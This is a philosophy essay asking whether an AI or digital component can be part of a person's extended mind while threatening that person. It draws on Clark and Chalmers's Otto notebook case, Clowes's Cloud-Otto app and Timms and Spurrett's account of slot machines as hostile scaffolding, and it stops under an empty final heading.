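# Can an AI system be part of a person's mind and also threaten that person?

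## The puzzle and the terms needed to state it

The extended mind thesis is the view in the philosophy of mind that things outside a person's brain and body can be constitutive parts of that person's mind, meaning that they help make it up. A cup of coffee affects a mind too, but nobody counts the coffee as part of it. The best-known defence of the thesis is *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998). Clark and Chalmers argued that when something outside the head does a job that everyone would count as part of thinking if it happened inside the head, it is part of thinking too. Philosophers now call this the parity principle.

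Their examples were modest ones, such as a notebook, the letter tiles in Scrabble and the button that rotates a falling block in the video game Tetris. AI systems do more of the cognitive work. In *AI Extenders*, Hernández-Orallo and Vold define a cognitive extender as an external element, physical or virtual, that enables or improves a person's cognition through close coupling, and whose removal takes away all of that benefit or more. An AI extender is one that runs on AI. In their example, a person who sends a novel to a machine and gets it back in another language has handed the job over. A person who knows a little of both languages uses the system as an extender by working through the text with it, learning where it fails and correcting what makes no sense. The two together can translate much better than either could alone.

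People usually describe the dangers of AI like those of any other product, as harm that an external system does to its user. This description fits badly if the system is part of the user.

### Three claims that cannot all be true

Each of the following is plausible by itself.

1. An AI component can be a constitutive part of a person.
2. Such a component can threaten the person while it is a part.
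3. Whatever threatens a person is not part of that person.

Anyone who accepts the first two claims must accept that a part of a person can threaten that person, which the last claim denies. A threat here is a real prospect of harm, with or without ill will. The words "while it is a part" matter because the claims would be consistent if a component stopped being part of the person as soon as it became dangerous.

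The claim that a threat cannot be part of what it threatens should be given up, because it is false of bodies. A tumour grows from the patient's own cells, feeds on the patient's blood, and can kill the patient. It threatens itself as well as the rest of the body, because if the patient dies, so does the tumour. Autoimmune disease is a counterexample even if a tumour doesn't count as part of the body because it does nothing useful there. In type 1 diabetes, the patient's immune system destroys the cells of the pancreas that make insulin. The same system clears infections, and no doctor would call it a foreign body.

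These cases involve no contradiction because a part is not identical with its whole. Even on the odd assumption that nothing can harm itself, it would follow only that a tumour cannot harm the tumour. Concluding that it cannot harm the patient would require a further premise, that whatever harms a person is not part of that person, and this does not follow from the meanings of "part" and "harm".

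Perhaps the mistake is easy to make because writers on the extended mind have so often looked at harm that other people do to the external part of a mind, rather than harm that part does to the person. Clark and Chalmers suggested that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. Clowes (2020), in *The Internet Extended Person*, mentions a paper on whether stealing a smartphone is closer to assault than to theft.

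### When belonging depends on endorsement or unity

A cell that grows in a body is part of that body, even if it later forms a tumour. Some philosophers set a stricter test for what belongs to a person. Harry Frankfurt holds that a desire is external to a person who does not identify with it. Christine Korsgaard holds that a person has to make herself into one agent by choosing and acting on principles. If a part of a person must be endorsed, or must help hold the agent together, a threatening component seems bound to fail the test. The claim that a part of a person cannot threaten her would then follow from a theory of persons, and the example of tumours would not refute it.

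Clowes reaches a verdict of this kind about internet services. He takes the word "exoself" from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* and uses it for a computational system that is a proper part of what makes someone the person they are. Some systems look like exoselves, and people rely on them as if they were, yet they undermine their users' coherence as agents. Clowes calls these doppelgangers, with Jekyll and Hyde in mind, and treats them as fakes. This is partly right, since a service can exploit its user's trust by passing for part of the user. But people also undermine their own coherence without any technology, by brooding or by putting things off. If everything that undermines a person's coherence is an impostor, it is hard to explain how anyone can have a fault of their own.

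These tests also exclude fewer threats than they seem to. A smoker can endorse a habit that may be fatal, so endorsement does not rule out threats to health. A scheduling assistant might contribute to someone's unity by keeping their days organized for years, yet threaten that person by weakening their ability to manage without it.

Much also depends on how strong an attitude the theory requires a person to take toward a mental state. In *Persons and the Extended-Mind Thesis*, Baker (2009) counts a mental state as the person's, and not merely the underlying machinery's, if the person can come to acknowledge it as her own. An unconscious desire that surfaces only in therapy qualifies. The person need not approve of the state, and people often recognise with dismay that a jealous or cruel wish is theirs. The harder puzzle therefore applies to fewer cases, those where the harm is the very thing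 that the theory treats as disqualifying. These involve a component that splits an agent, if the theory requires unity, or one that drives people to do what they reject, if it requires endorsement.

### Senses of "part of" and kinds of threat

A component is part of the mind's workings if it carries out some of the perceiving, remembering or calculating. Baker's example is the cochlear implant, which gives hearing to profoundly deaf people by stimulating the ear electrically. Surgeons can fit one in a six-month-old baby, who may then learn to hear and speak almost normally. The implant carries out part of the process by which that child hears, although it is not biological.

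Whether a component of a mind is also part of the person who governs that mind is a further question. Clowes assumes that a system can be part of someone's mind without being part of what makes them a person, and he looks for the difference in the system's function. It might hold the memories from which people build the story of their lives, or the skills that define them. It might also support their capacity to examine their desires and regulate themselves, which is the role closest to governing.

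Clark and Chalmers moved directly from an extended mind to an extended self. They reasoned that a person's standing beliefs are part of who that person is, and that some of those beliefs may be stored in a notebook. Anyone who disagreed, they argued, would have to limit the self to whatever is conscious at the moment. Baker rightly calls this a false choice, because a belief can be someone's own even if the paper that stores it is not part of them. On her view, persons are agents with a first-person perspective, and their bodies constitute them. An implant that is permanently in place and integrated with the body's functioning is part of the body. A computer across the room that a paralysed person steers by thought is not, although it may take part in that person's thinking. In both cases the person does the governing, not the device.

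People can lack felt ownership, the experience of something as part of themselves, for things that are part of them, and can have it for things that are not. Clowes retells Clark's story about a man whose software agent has run since he was five, feeding his taste for the weird and exotic for three and a half decades. When the agent stops working, he feels flat and uninspired for months before he notices why. The agent had helped to make him who he was, but he had never felt that it was part of him. Baker reports a finding about macaques that illustrates the opposite error. After as little as thirty seconds with a rake, the region of space to which a monkey's visual system responds lengthens as if the rake were part of the arm. If the monkey also feels that the rake is part of itself, that feeling is misleading.

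There are also different kinds of threat. A component threatens a person's interests if it endangers their health, money, time or grasp of the truth, even if they still make every decision. Hernández-Orallo and Vold expect badly designed extenders to cause mental idleness, dependency and atrophy. Atrophy is the worst of these, because a person whose abilities have atrophied is worse off without the device than they were before they had it.

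A threat to self-government concerns who or what determines the person's actions. Hernández-Orallo and Vold foresee this threat too. In their view, because users are lazy and companies want profit, designers may let an extender take on more and more while the user's own gains lag behind, until the user loses control of the arrangement. A threat to unity or survival is the prospect that someone will stop being a single agent or die. It does not follow from a loss of self-government, because a thoroughly manipulated person can still be coherent.

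| Term | What it means | Question to put to a case |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the mind's workings | The component carries out some of the perceiving, remembering, calculating or deciding | Does it do some of the thinking, or only supply material for it? |
| Part of the person who governs | The component belongs to the standpoint from which the person endorses, rejects and directs | Does the person judge with it, or pass judgement on it? |
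| Felt as oneself | The person experiences the component as part of themselves | How does it seem to the person, whatever the facts are? |
| Threat to interests | Health, money, time or true belief is at risk | Is the person likely to end up worse off? |
| Threat to self-government | Something other than the person's own judgement may come to settle what they do | Who or what is deciding? |
| Threat to unity or survival | The person may stop being one agent, or die | Will there still be one person there? |

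Three ways of belonging and three kinds of threat give nine pairings. The claim that a threat cannot be a part would have to hold for all nine. Theories of endorsement and unity support it at most where belonging means being part of the person who governs and the threat is to self-government or unity.

### Constitution and causal coupling

The argument so far assumes that an AI component can be part of a person in at least one of these senses. Many philosophers deny this of the devices people carry. In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa accuse Clark of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", which is to conclude that a thing is part of a thinker's mind because it interacts closely with the thinker. They point out that the nerve cells leading into a muscle are coupled to it, and make it contract by releasing chemical signals, but are not part of the muscle.

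Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, makes a similar point about explanation. To understand Germany's invasion of Poland, a historian has to know about the German economy of the 1920s, but that economy was not part of the invasion. Rupert prefers to say that cognition is embedded, meaning that it depends heavily on things outside the organism but still takes place within it. The same caution applies to the definition of an extender. If a person loses an ability when someone removes a device, the ability depended on the device, but this doesn't by itself show that the device was part of the person's mind, just as muscles depend on nerves without the nerves being part of the muscles.

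In a reply printed after Adams and Aizawa's chapter, Clark points out that no single brain cell thinks either. The right kind of coupling gives an object a role in a larger system that thinks, without making the object itself a thinker. Chalmers, in *Extended Cognition and Extended Consciousness*, adds that the case for the thesis rests on the parity principle and was never an inference from coupling to constitution. The case therefore doesn't commit the plain fallacy it was accused of. But the two sides still have to settle what makes a process cognitive, because the parity principle can't be applied without knowing that.

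Adams and Aizawa (2001), in *The bounds of cognition*, propose two conditions for cognition. The process must involve "non-derived" content. Ink in a notebook means something only because people have agreed on what the marks stand for, while a thought needs no such agreement. The process must also work the way cognitive processes work. In their view, a chess computer fails this second condition because it searches millions of positions, while a grandmaster considers very few. They concede that nobody has a finished theory of what makes a process cognitive, and Clark does not offer one.

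Most of this dispute does not apply to implants. Adams and Aizawa think that being inside the brain obviously cannot be what makes a process cognitive. They claim only that, as things stand, no cognition happens outside the brain. Clark imagines a woman, Diva, who loses the ability to do simple division after minor brain damage and regains it when someone connects an external silicon circuit to her brain. Chalmers notes that Adams, Aizawa and Rupert, the thesis's most persistent opponents, all accept that cognition can extend in a case like hers.

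Chalmers points out that a notebook's owner has to use perception to read it and action to write in it. Many people feel that the mind lies between the boundaries of perception and action, and he regards this as by far the strongest objection to the extended mind. Diva's circuit is inside those boundaries, and brain-computer interfaces seem to him closer to her circuit than to a notebook.

*Memory, identity, and technology* (van der Weij and Erden, 2025) discusses a device of this sort that researchers in the United States are developing, a memory prosthesis for people with Alzheimer's disease that uses electrodes implanted in the brain. The developers assume, as Clark does about Diva, that a device can replace a damaged part of the brain if it performs the same function.

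Being inside the skull does not by itself make a device part of the mind. Clark and Chalmers imagined a neural implant that rotates Tetris blocks, and Adams and Aizawa objected that the description omitted the deciding facts about what the implant represents and how it processes it. By their standard, an implant that restored a damaged memory circuit could qualify as part of the mind, while one that ran a chess engine might be only a tool inside the head. Baker would count both as parts of the body if they were permanent and properly integrated. So even the sternest critics of the extended mind have to allow that an artificial component could be part of a person's mind and go wrong there, which means they face the puzzle too. Phones and chatbots differ from implants because their users reach them only through eyes, ears and fingers. Someone who sides with Adams and Aizawa about those devices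 faces no puzzle, because any danger they pose is an ordinary one from outside the mind.

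## Otto's notebook and the app that changed its purpose

The best-known candidate for an external part of a mind is a paper notebook. Clark and Chalmers imagined two people who hear about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York and decide to see it. Inga thinks, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and sets off. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he carries a notebook everywhere, writes down what he learns and looks it up when he needs it. He finds the museum's address in his notebook and sets off too.

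Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she called the address to mind. Clark and Chalmers think the same is true of Otto before he opened his notebook, because the entry does for him what memory does for her. The usual objection is that Otto believed only that the address was in the notebook, and formed a belief about the street when he read the entry. In *Memento's Revenge*, a later reply to critics, Clark replies that nobody describes Inga as believing that her memory contains the address and then consulting it. She just uses her memory, and Otto is so used to his notebook that he uses it the same way.

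Clark and Chalmers also imagined a twin of Otto who had mistakenly written in his notebook that the museum was on 51st Street. The two men are physically identical from the skin inwards, but the twin walks to 51st Street, and Clark and Chalmers conclude that he believes the museum is there. An extended belief can therefore still be a person's own even if it is false and sends him the wrong way.

### The trust and glue conditions

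Clark and Chalmers picked out four features of Otto's case to explain why his notebook qualifies when most written information does not. Philosophers now call these the trust and glue conditions. First, the notebook is a constant in his life, and he rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant. A guidebook that he opened once would not count. Second, he can get at the information easily, though not always. He can't read the notebook in the dark, but Inga can't consult her memory while she sleeps, and she still has her beliefs then. Third, when he reads an entry, he automatically endorses it. Fourth, he consciously endorsed the information at some time in the past, which is why it is there.

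Clark and Chalmers were unsure about past endorsement, because people can perhaps acquire beliefs they never endorsed, through subliminal perception or memory tampering. Clark later left it off the list. He also specified that to trust the information, the person should not usually scrutinize it and should find it about as trustworthy as a clear memory. In his view, mobile access to Google failed the trust condition.

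### Cloud-Otto

Clowes gives Otto a smartphone and calls him Cloud-Otto. Cloud-Otto gets around New York with an app named WeGo, into which he has entered the ten places he most likes to visit. Each day the app gives him spoken directions to the next place on the list, then moves that place to the bottom once he has been there. If he goes to the Museum of Modern Art today, he will not be back for nine days, not counting Sundays, when the app reminds him to go to church.

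Then the company changes the service. It emails him the new terms, but the message arrives during a busy afternoon at the Empire State Building and he doesn't read it properly. Unless he opts out or pays for a subscription, the app will now replace his favourites with the ten places that visitors to New York rate most highly, and send him each day to whichever got the best rating in the past week. So far that has always been the Empire State Building, so he goes there every day, unaware that anything has changed.

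| Condition | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Constant use | He carries the phone everywhere and plans each day by the app | The same |
| Easy access | A notification gives him his destination, with directions | The same |
| Automatic endorsement | He goes where the app sends him without a second thought | The same |
| Past endorsement | He chose the ten places himself | He never chose the visitors' list |

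The app still meets every condition that Clark and Chalmers were sure of. It doesn't clearly fail the one they were less sure of, past endorsement, because the Empire State Building seems to have been one of Otto's own ten places, so he once endorsed going there, though not every day.

Clowes thinks WeGo also passes a stricter test from the philosopher Kim Sterelny, who counts a thing as part of someone's mind only if the person has customised it and come to rely on those customisations. A map of the London Underground fails, however much a forgetful commuter depends on it, because millions of people use the same map in the same way. Clowes probably judges the updated app too generously. Otto's habits still fit WeGo, but the choices he entered no longer affect where he goes, and he gets the same as any visitor who hadn't paid.

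The trust and glue conditions are still met after the change because they describe how Otto treats the information, and he treats it as he always did. They don't cover whose purposes the information serves.

### Exoself or doppelganger

Clowes finds it very odd to count WeGo as part of Otto when Otto cannot control it, or even notice that it has stopped doing what he wanted. He attributes the problem to a lack of reflective transparency, his term for the degree to which a system lets users see how it works, usually by letting them choose and adjust what it shows. This is different from ease of use. Users of a well-designed app stop noticing it, as a carpenter absorbed in hammering stops noticing the hammer, and they are then least likely to examine it.

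Clowes takes from Frankfurt the idea that persons can take sides for or against their own desires, and from the philosopher of action Michael Bratman the idea that they govern themselves by making and reviewing plans. Otto can't do either with a process he can't see. Clowes therefore concludes that WeGo is no longer an exoself, a system that helps make Otto who he is, and is better regarded as a doppelganger, even if its designers meant no harm.

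Clowes allows that someone could still call the app part of Otto's mind, but he thinks it would then be difficult to see Otto as a coherent agent at all. That seems too strong for this case. One false belief, that the Empire State Building is next on his list, explains everything Otto does, and people can act coherently on false beliefs. Clowes makes a better point in a note: Otto's beliefs about his destination now depend on WeGo's other users. If the ratings changed, his beliefs would change too, even though he hadn't learned or reconsidered anything. This is a loss of self-government, but it doesn't show that the app has stopped doing part of his thinking.

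Opacity can't be the whole explanation either. The update did reduce reflective transparency, because Otto used to know the rule and could edit the list. But a company can also help a user by changing an app without telling them. Clowes, Smart and Heersmink, in *The Ethics of the Extended Mind*, describe someone whose display supplies facts about women's basketball. The manufacturer fixes a bug that produced wrong answers. The user's beliefs change without the user's knowledge, but it is hard to see why the user would object. WeGo differs from the basketball app because its new purpose conflicts with what its user wants from it.

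The verdict may depend partly on the word "exoself". Sandberg (2021), in *Post-Human Design*, defines exoselves as systems linked to the self "in a cooperative way". If cooperation is part of the definition, a hostile exoself is impossible, much as a hostile friend is. But this follows only from how the word is defined, and a hostile system might still be part of a mind. Sandberg also notes that third parties can manipulate exoselves, so even he does not seem to think they are safe.

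Clowes accepts that a system can start as an exoself and become a doppelganger when its algorithms change. If WeGo stopped being part of Otto's mind when it was updated, the case is not evidence that part of a person's mind can threaten that person. People who think the app was never part of his mind can simply call it hostile scaffolding, an outside structure that harms its user in someone else's interest.

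### Biological memory is opaque too

Clowes raises an objection to his own view. Nobody can inspect the workings of their own memory, and by the parity principle an external system shouldn't have to meet a standard that the brain fails. Clark points out that memory also misleads people, since recall is largely reconstruction and a clever experimenter can give someone a false memory of the colour of a car in an accident. A witness who had written the colour in a notebook could not be misled in that way.

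Clowes replies by quoting the philosopher Orestis Palermos, who holds that people can be responsible for their beliefs without reflecting on how they form them, as long as their mental capacities are connected so that they would notice and respond if something went wrong. Inga has never examined her memory, but if it sent her to 51st Street, she would find no museum there and correct herself. Clowes thinks this is on the right track, and adds that people who pay attention can develop a feel for how even an opaque system tends to prompt them. He fears that agents who cannot regulate themselves by their own plans may stop being integrated agents, which is worse than making errors.

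Noticing is a better test than inspection because brains can pass it, but it gives an awkward result for Otto. Anyone with a working memory would become suspicious of WeGo after it sent them up the Empire State Building about three times in a row. Otto presumably doesn't because he has Alzheimer's disease. The failure to notice is at least partly in his brain, so the same app with the same update would pass the test if Inga used it. It would be strange if the people who most need such aids could not have them as part of their minds because of that need.

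The test would also exclude parts of some people's brains. Clowes mentions a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks who had Korsakoff syndrome, a severe memory disorder, and did not realise that anything was missing until someone pressed him about it. His memory had gone badly wrong, but it was still his. Palermos seems to have described a mind in good order. People need that order to know things and govern themselves, but they can lose it while the faulty part remains part of their mind.

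A recent proposal about AI has the same problem. Oliveira (2025), in *Rethinking Human-AI interactions through the maintainability*, argues that the trust and glue conditions tacitly assume that people can go on deciding whether to stay coupled to a device. An AI system might meet the conditions at first, and its user might later lose the ability to re-evaluate it. Oliveira therefore adds a condition of "maintainability", which keeps the person in control of the coupling. It is sensible to demand this of a manufacturer, but it is too strong as a condition for being part of someone's mind, because nobody can decide to uncouple from their own memory. Clark gives a more general reason not to make control the test. If the mind includes only whatever has final control, it may shrink to the frontal lobes, or disappear if nothing in the brain has final control.

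### What happens when Otto finds out

Suppose a friend tells Cloud-Otto what the update did. He will presumably stop going wherever the app sends him, or at least think first. But automatic endorsement was one of the conditions for the app to be part of his mind, so once he is suspicious, it no longer is. WeGo can apparently threaten Otto from within only while he doesn't know about the threat, and it becomes an ordinary external danger as soon as he does.

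Sterelny also objected that notebooks and other tools lie in a shared space where people can sabotage them, so we are wary of them in a way that we aren't of our own memories. Clark replies that people often aren't wary at all. Viewers of a film clip miss large changes to a scene while attending to something else, and stage magicians depend on such lapses. Clark suggests that this unguarded reliance helps the case for the extended mind. If he is right, the reliance that helps make a tool part of a person's mind also exposes that person to anyone who tampers with the tool.

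In this respect WeGo is unlike a tumour, which remains after it is diagnosed. But the puzzle arises even before Otto discovers what the app is doing. If it misdirects him for weeks while it is part of his mind, then a part of a person's mind can threaten that person. The remaining question is whether the app can still do so after he knows.

Clark and Chalmers suggested past endorsement as an additional condition, so it can only rule things out. Here it rules out the visitors' list as of the day of the update, before the list has misled anyone. Finding out about a fraud today doesn't change what someone endorsed last year, but if past endorsement replaced present trust, it would let in far too much. Every opinion in an old diary would still be a belief of the person who wrote it, including opinions given up long ago.

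A looser version might require only that Otto had endorsed the purpose for which the app chooses his destinations. This would separate the two apps, since the basketball fan wanted accurate facts and got them, while Otto wanted his own favourites in turn. It also fits the view of Hernández-Orallo and Vold, quoted by Clowes and colleagues, that changes to an AI extender are comparable to changes to the brain and that updates require informed consent. An email that Otto did not read properly falls well short of informed consent. But endorsement of purpose is more useful for deciding whether the company wronged Otto than for deciding where his mind ends, because as a test of what belongs to his mind it would again exclude every hostile update from the start.

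A more promising possibility is that Otto keeps depending on WeGo after he stops trusting it. He may know what the app has become and still be unable to plan a day without it, so he goes on consulting it and checks what he can. Dependence alone doesn't make the app part of him. In Rupert's example, the invasion of Poland depended on the German economy, but the economy wasn't part of the invasion. Still, Otto's continued dependence suggests that trust matters less to whether the app is part of his mind than it seemed to. When Inga learns that she has misremembered an address, she still has the memory even though she no longer believes it. A woman in the early stages of dementia may come to distrust nearly everything she remembers, but her memory is still her own.

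By parity, Otto's discovery should remove a false belief from his mind but not the app, as long as the app still does some of his remembering. Clark's wording leaves some room for this, since he requires only that people not *usually* scrutinise the information. The app could then remain part of Otto's mind even though he knows it is a threat, but something other than trust would have to explain why it is part of his mind.

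### Tampering as assault

In *The Ethics of Extended Cognition*, Carter and Palermos argue that a device is part of someone's cognitive system if the person and the device continuously affect each other, in feedback loops so dense that nobody can divide the process into separate inputs and outputs. Trust plays no role in this test. Laptops can pass it, and so can pen and paper when someone uses them to solve a hard mathematical problem. Shopping lists and phone numbers stored on a SIM card fail because the influence runs only one way. A device that passes can remain part of the system even if the person becomes suspicious of it, since a wary user who keeps checking and correcting it may interact with it more than a trusting one.

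Otto's notebook does rather badly here because an address in a notebook is much like a number on a SIM card. WeGo does better before the update, when Otto's list and his visits determine where it sends him next. The update removes most of that feedback. As Clowes notes, the phone still reports Otto's location and receives directions in return, but Otto's preferences no longer affect the destination. Perhaps the app's navigating is still part of Otto's thinking, but its choice of destination is not.

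Carter and Palermos argue that damaging a device can be an assault. They define personal assault as intentional harm to a part of a person that is responsible for mental or other faculties. On their account, a properly integrated external device can be such a part, so intentionally compromising it plausibly counts as personal assault. Their definition draws on a precedent in UK law, under which bodily injury may include injury to the parts of the body responsible for a person's mental faculties. Reading "parts of the body" to include a laptop is a stretch, but Carter and Palermos think the precedent identifies those parts by what they do and leaves open what they are made of.

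Carter and Palermos compare two people whose laptops stop working because a hacker has hidden malware in an application. One laptop is new. The owner of the other has spent two years arranging its folders, shortcuts and settings to suit the way he works, and they argue that only he is the victim of an assault. To the objection that he can buy another laptop, they reply that if this mattered, maiming someone's natural arm would become mere property damage once bionic arms worked equally well. They concede that backups may, for now, make attacks on hardware less serious. The same question then arises about attacks on the backups and on people's online accounts.

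Carter and Palermos's most persuasive example is Neil Harbisson, an artist who has seen only in monochrome since birth and hears colours through a device fixed into the bone of his skull. In 2012 police officers who thought he was filming them tried to pull it off. Carter and Palermos imagine that the officers had damaged the device but left the rest of him untouched, so that the colours he heard were confusingly inverted. They say this would be the same kind of harm as scrambling the colours that a person with ordinary eyesight sees.

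They say the argument deserves serious consideration but don't recommend that anyone accept it. In Cardiff University's *Mind my extended mind* (2023), Palermos calls a change in the law highly contentious and admits that it is unclear how to decide which devices count. Clowes and colleagues add that a company would have to study how someone uses a device to find out whether it is part of that person's mind, which would itself invade the person's privacy.

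Destroying a device is an assault only if the device is part of the person when it is attacked. It doesn't have to remain part of the person afterwards, just as cutting off a finger is an assault even though the finger is no longer attached. Tampering, however, requires the device to remain part of the person. An attacker can invert the colours that Harbisson hears only if the damaged device still works as his sense organ. Clowes and colleagues imagine an intruder who changes the museum's address in Otto's notebook to 43rd Street while he sleeps. Clark and Chalmers had asked whether Otto would believe such an entry, but gave no answer. Clowes and colleagues say that the intruder seems to have changed one of Otto's beliefs, which can be true only if the altered entry is part of his mind as the original was. Otherwise, the intruder has deleted a belief and replaced it with a false entry that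 Otto doesn't yet believe.

This is hard to reconcile with Clowes's verdict on WeGo, if that verdict is about Otto's mind. In both cases someone secretly alters what Otto relies on, and he goes to the wrong place. Clowes could reply that a notebook is at least open to inspection, but inspecting it would help Otto little, since he can't remember what he wrote. A better reply would be that the corrupted component remains part of Otto's mind in both cases, and that WeGo has only stopped being part of the person who governs.

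## Gambling machines and smartphones that serve their makers

Cloud-Otto's app is invented, but the gambling industry has spent decades building real machines that work against the people who rely on them for a judgement. Timms and Spurrett use these machines as their main example in *Hostile Scaffolding*. They think philosophers have paid too much attention to tools that help their users.

### Scaffolding that helps and scaffolding that harms

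Timms and Spurrett define cognitive scaffolding as external structure that changes the cognitive demands of a task. The structure can be an object, a process, a system of symbols or another person. They use "cognitive" to cover moods and motives as well as memory and reasoning. A jacket left on the bathroom door handle counts as scaffolding because its owner no longer has to remember to dress smartly in the morning.

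Scaffolding is benign if the change it makes serves the interests of the person attempting the task. It is hostile if the change undermines those interests and serves someone else's. A calendar that wastes its owner's time is neither, because nobody gains. Someone else's gain isn't enough to make scaffolding hostile. If a woman spends so long arranging her time-management software that a competitor beats her, the software is hostile only if the competitor helped cause this, for instance by recommending it in the hope of that result. The interests that count are the person's actual ones, whether or not the person knows what they are. Where these are hard to establish, Timms and Spurrett either argue for a view of the person's overall interests or, more simply, ask whether the scaffolding helps the person succeed at the task.

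They also distinguish shallow from deep scaffolding. Shallow scaffolding is a cue or a label, like the jacket or the sign on a toilet door. Deep scaffolding does a significant share of the computing. A wall planner and a bag of paper notes can hold the same appointments, but two free days in a row are visible at a glance on the planner, because it represents dates as positions. The difference is one of degree, and either kind can be benign or hostile.

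Timms and Spurrett do not use "hostile scaffolding" to imply that the harmful thing is outside the mind. By "external" they mean largely outside the skull or skin, as Otto's notebook is. They accept that deep scaffolding can extend a person's cognition, but they consider this a weaker claim than saying it extends the mind. They say in a note that the boundaries of minds are not their subject.

### How a slot machine misleads its player

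Many people gamble for fun and expect to lose some money, so Timms and Spurrett don't count every loss as a harm. They focus on the decision players repeatedly face about whether to keep playing. The player's and the casino's interests differ here, because a player who stops gambling also stops losing money to the casino.

Players need some idea of their chance of winning to decide sensibly whether to play, and early mechanical gambling machines let them estimate it. The Liberty Bell of 1899 had three reels with five symbols each. A reel could stop at a symbol or between two symbols, so it had ten stopping points. A play cost one nickel and three bells paid ten. Anyone who watched for long enough could learn how often each symbol came up. If each reel had a single bell and was equally likely to stop at each point, three bells would appear once in 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 plays. These odds also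 limited the prize, since a machine that paid more than a thousand nickels for three bells would have lost money.

In electronic machines, a random number generator determines the result, and the reels only display it. A technique called virtual reel mapping, which Telnaes patented in 1984, lets the generator draw from many more numbers than the visible reel has stops. Designers then assign most of the extra numbers to blanks or low-paying symbols. If the generator draws from fifty numbers for each of the Liberty Bell's reels, and only one of the fifty stands for the bell, the chance of three bells falls from one in 1,000 to one in 125,000, but the reels look the same. The owner can advertise a huge jackpot and still make a profit. Telnaes could have lengthened the odds honestly with more or larger reels, but he noted that players see such machines as worse bets. He therefore wrote in the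 patent that it is important for a machine to be "perceived to present greater chances of payoff" than it has.

Reel mapping also distorts the player's sense of how close a losing play came. On a reel with ten equally likely stops, the bell lands one place from the winning line in two plays out of ten. If designers assign ten of the fifty numbers to each of the two blanks next to the bell, this happens in four plays out of ten, while the bell itself comes up only once in fifty. Timms and Spurrett cite several studies in which near misses kept people playing longer, though they acknowledge that some researchers doubt the effect. One manufacturer, Universal, gained market share with machines that showed near misses several times more often than chance would. After a dispute in Nevada, some kinds of fabricated near miss became unacceptable there, but reel mapping still produces near misses as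 a by-product.

Other features give players a false sense of control. Manufacturers designed handles that felt as if they were loading springs, and some machines had buttons that stopped the reels but didn't affect the result. People played significantly longer when they had stop buttons. Some machines also let players bet on several lines at once and give them frequent small "wins", some smaller than the bet, which makes it harder for players to tell whether they are ahead.

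Casinos also try to predict when a player is about to stop. Their first tracking system, in 1985, was a punch card that staff notched at every jackpot and players could exchange for rewards. Casinos now record every bet, how fast a player presses the buttons, when they take breaks and what they eat and drink. In 2005 the casino company Harrah's planned a system that would estimate how much each customer could lose before giving up. Shortly before that "pain point", an employee called a Luck Ambassador would bring the customer vouchers. The plan backfired because players, especially the most valuable ones, disliked the interruption. Less intrusive methods replaced it, such as crediting the player's machine with money that can be gambled but not withdrawn.

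Casinos gain from this because they earn more from a machine when people play longer and faster, and manufacturers gain by selling casinos the machines that best keep people playing. Timms and Spurrett take much of their evidence from a 2012 book by Schüll. They report that machines account for most cases of gambling addiction, and that addiction sets in much faster with machines than with other forms of gambling. They give no figures for the number of addicts or casino revenue, and they don't estimate how much each feature adds to playing time. But the patents leave little doubt about what the designers intended.

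The threat slot machines pose to players is well documented, but a slot machine is a poor candidate for part of anyone's mind. The player doesn't own it or take it home, and the casino does all the customising. At most, the player relies on the reels for some estimating over an evening.

### Why a spread-out mind is easier to exploit

Spurrett, in *The Extended Cuckoo*, argues that we should expect the two to go together more often. He starts from *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), in which the biologist Richard Dawkins argued that genes can spread through their effects outside the body as well as within it. A beaver's genes, for example, influence its dam as well as its teeth. Clark and others have often compared the extended mind to another of Dawkins's examples, the spider with its web. Spurrett points out that Dawkins was more interested in parasites, and mentions cuckoos on over five times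 as many pages as spiders' webs. A cuckoo chick in a reed warbler nest calls so insistently that the warblers bring it more food than they would bring a chick of their own. Dawkins concluded that the cuckoo's genes affect the warblers' behaviour, just as they affect the cuckoo's body.

Dawkins considered two ways for one animal to control another. It can present false signals to the other's senses, as the chick does, or it can act on the other's nervous system from inside, as some parasites do. Both assume that the victim's thinking happens inside the victim. Spurrett argues that if some of it happens outside, an exploiter can interfere with it there.

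He imagines reed warblers that put a marker in the nest after each feeding trip and stop for the day when they count three. A cuckoo chick could keep them working indefinitely by throwing out a marker whenever it saw more than one, because the count would never get past two. The chick would only have to alter their record, like the intruder who changes an address in Otto's notebook, and wouldn't need to deceive their senses or drug their brains.

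Real animals come close to this. A web filters and passes on information about what has landed on it, and the spider adjusts the threads to attend to some regions more than others. Some jumping spiders hunt web-builders by plucking the web. The vibrations they make provoke smaller spiders to attack but draw larger ones out only to inspect. Others advance when wind shakes the web and hides their movements. But these predators are still sending false signals or hiding true ones. Spurrett also describes a predator that loosens or cuts threads to distort the information the web passes on, but he is speculating. Timms and Spurrett admit that they have no convincing example of deep hostile scaffolding among animals other than humans.

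Spurrett draws from this the general prediction that a method of manipulation will probably occur if it brings its producer a net benefit and the relevant process of selection can discover it. In biology that process is natural selection, but companies can find such methods faster through research, by testing new versions of a product on some of their users, or with software that learns by reinforcement while people use it. This is a good reason to look for exploitation wherever people rely on outside structure, though how much of it exists depends on what it takes to carry out.

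### Sterelny's doubts

Sterelny thought that tampering with the resources people think with would usually be too difficult to be worthwhile. He agreed that someone might tamper with Otto's notebook, but he expected such attacks mainly in high-stakes dealings between individuals. Most of the resources people think with are public, and sharing makes them more reliable. Anyone who wanted to misdirect one passenger by altering maps of the underground would have to alter the copies in stations, in carriages and in print. In a Monty Python sketch, a Hungarian phrasebook makes its users say absurd things. Sterelny suggested that part of the joke is that it's hard to see what the phrasebook's author could gain, since he cannot know who will read the book, or when, or with what result.

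Timms and Spurrett reply that these considerations limit hostile scaffolding without ruling it out. A casino controls the whole building, so its customers have no other version to compare it with. It profits from anyone who walks in, so it doesn't need to single out a victim. It also watches each player and adjusts, which the phrasebook's writer couldn't do because he never learned what happened to his readers. Phones put companies in a similar position, because people carry them everywhere and they send back data on what people do.

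The reply is convincing, but it creates a difficulty for Sterelny, because his reassurance is weakest for the things most likely to be parts of minds. A map of the underground fails his own test for being part of someone's mind because its users don't customise it. The map is also his example of a resource that is safe from manipulation, and it is safe for much the same reason, since everyone uses the same map. Software that gives each person different directions or answers is a better candidate for part of that person's mind, but its users can't expose a fraud by comparing notes.

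### The smartphone as a parasite

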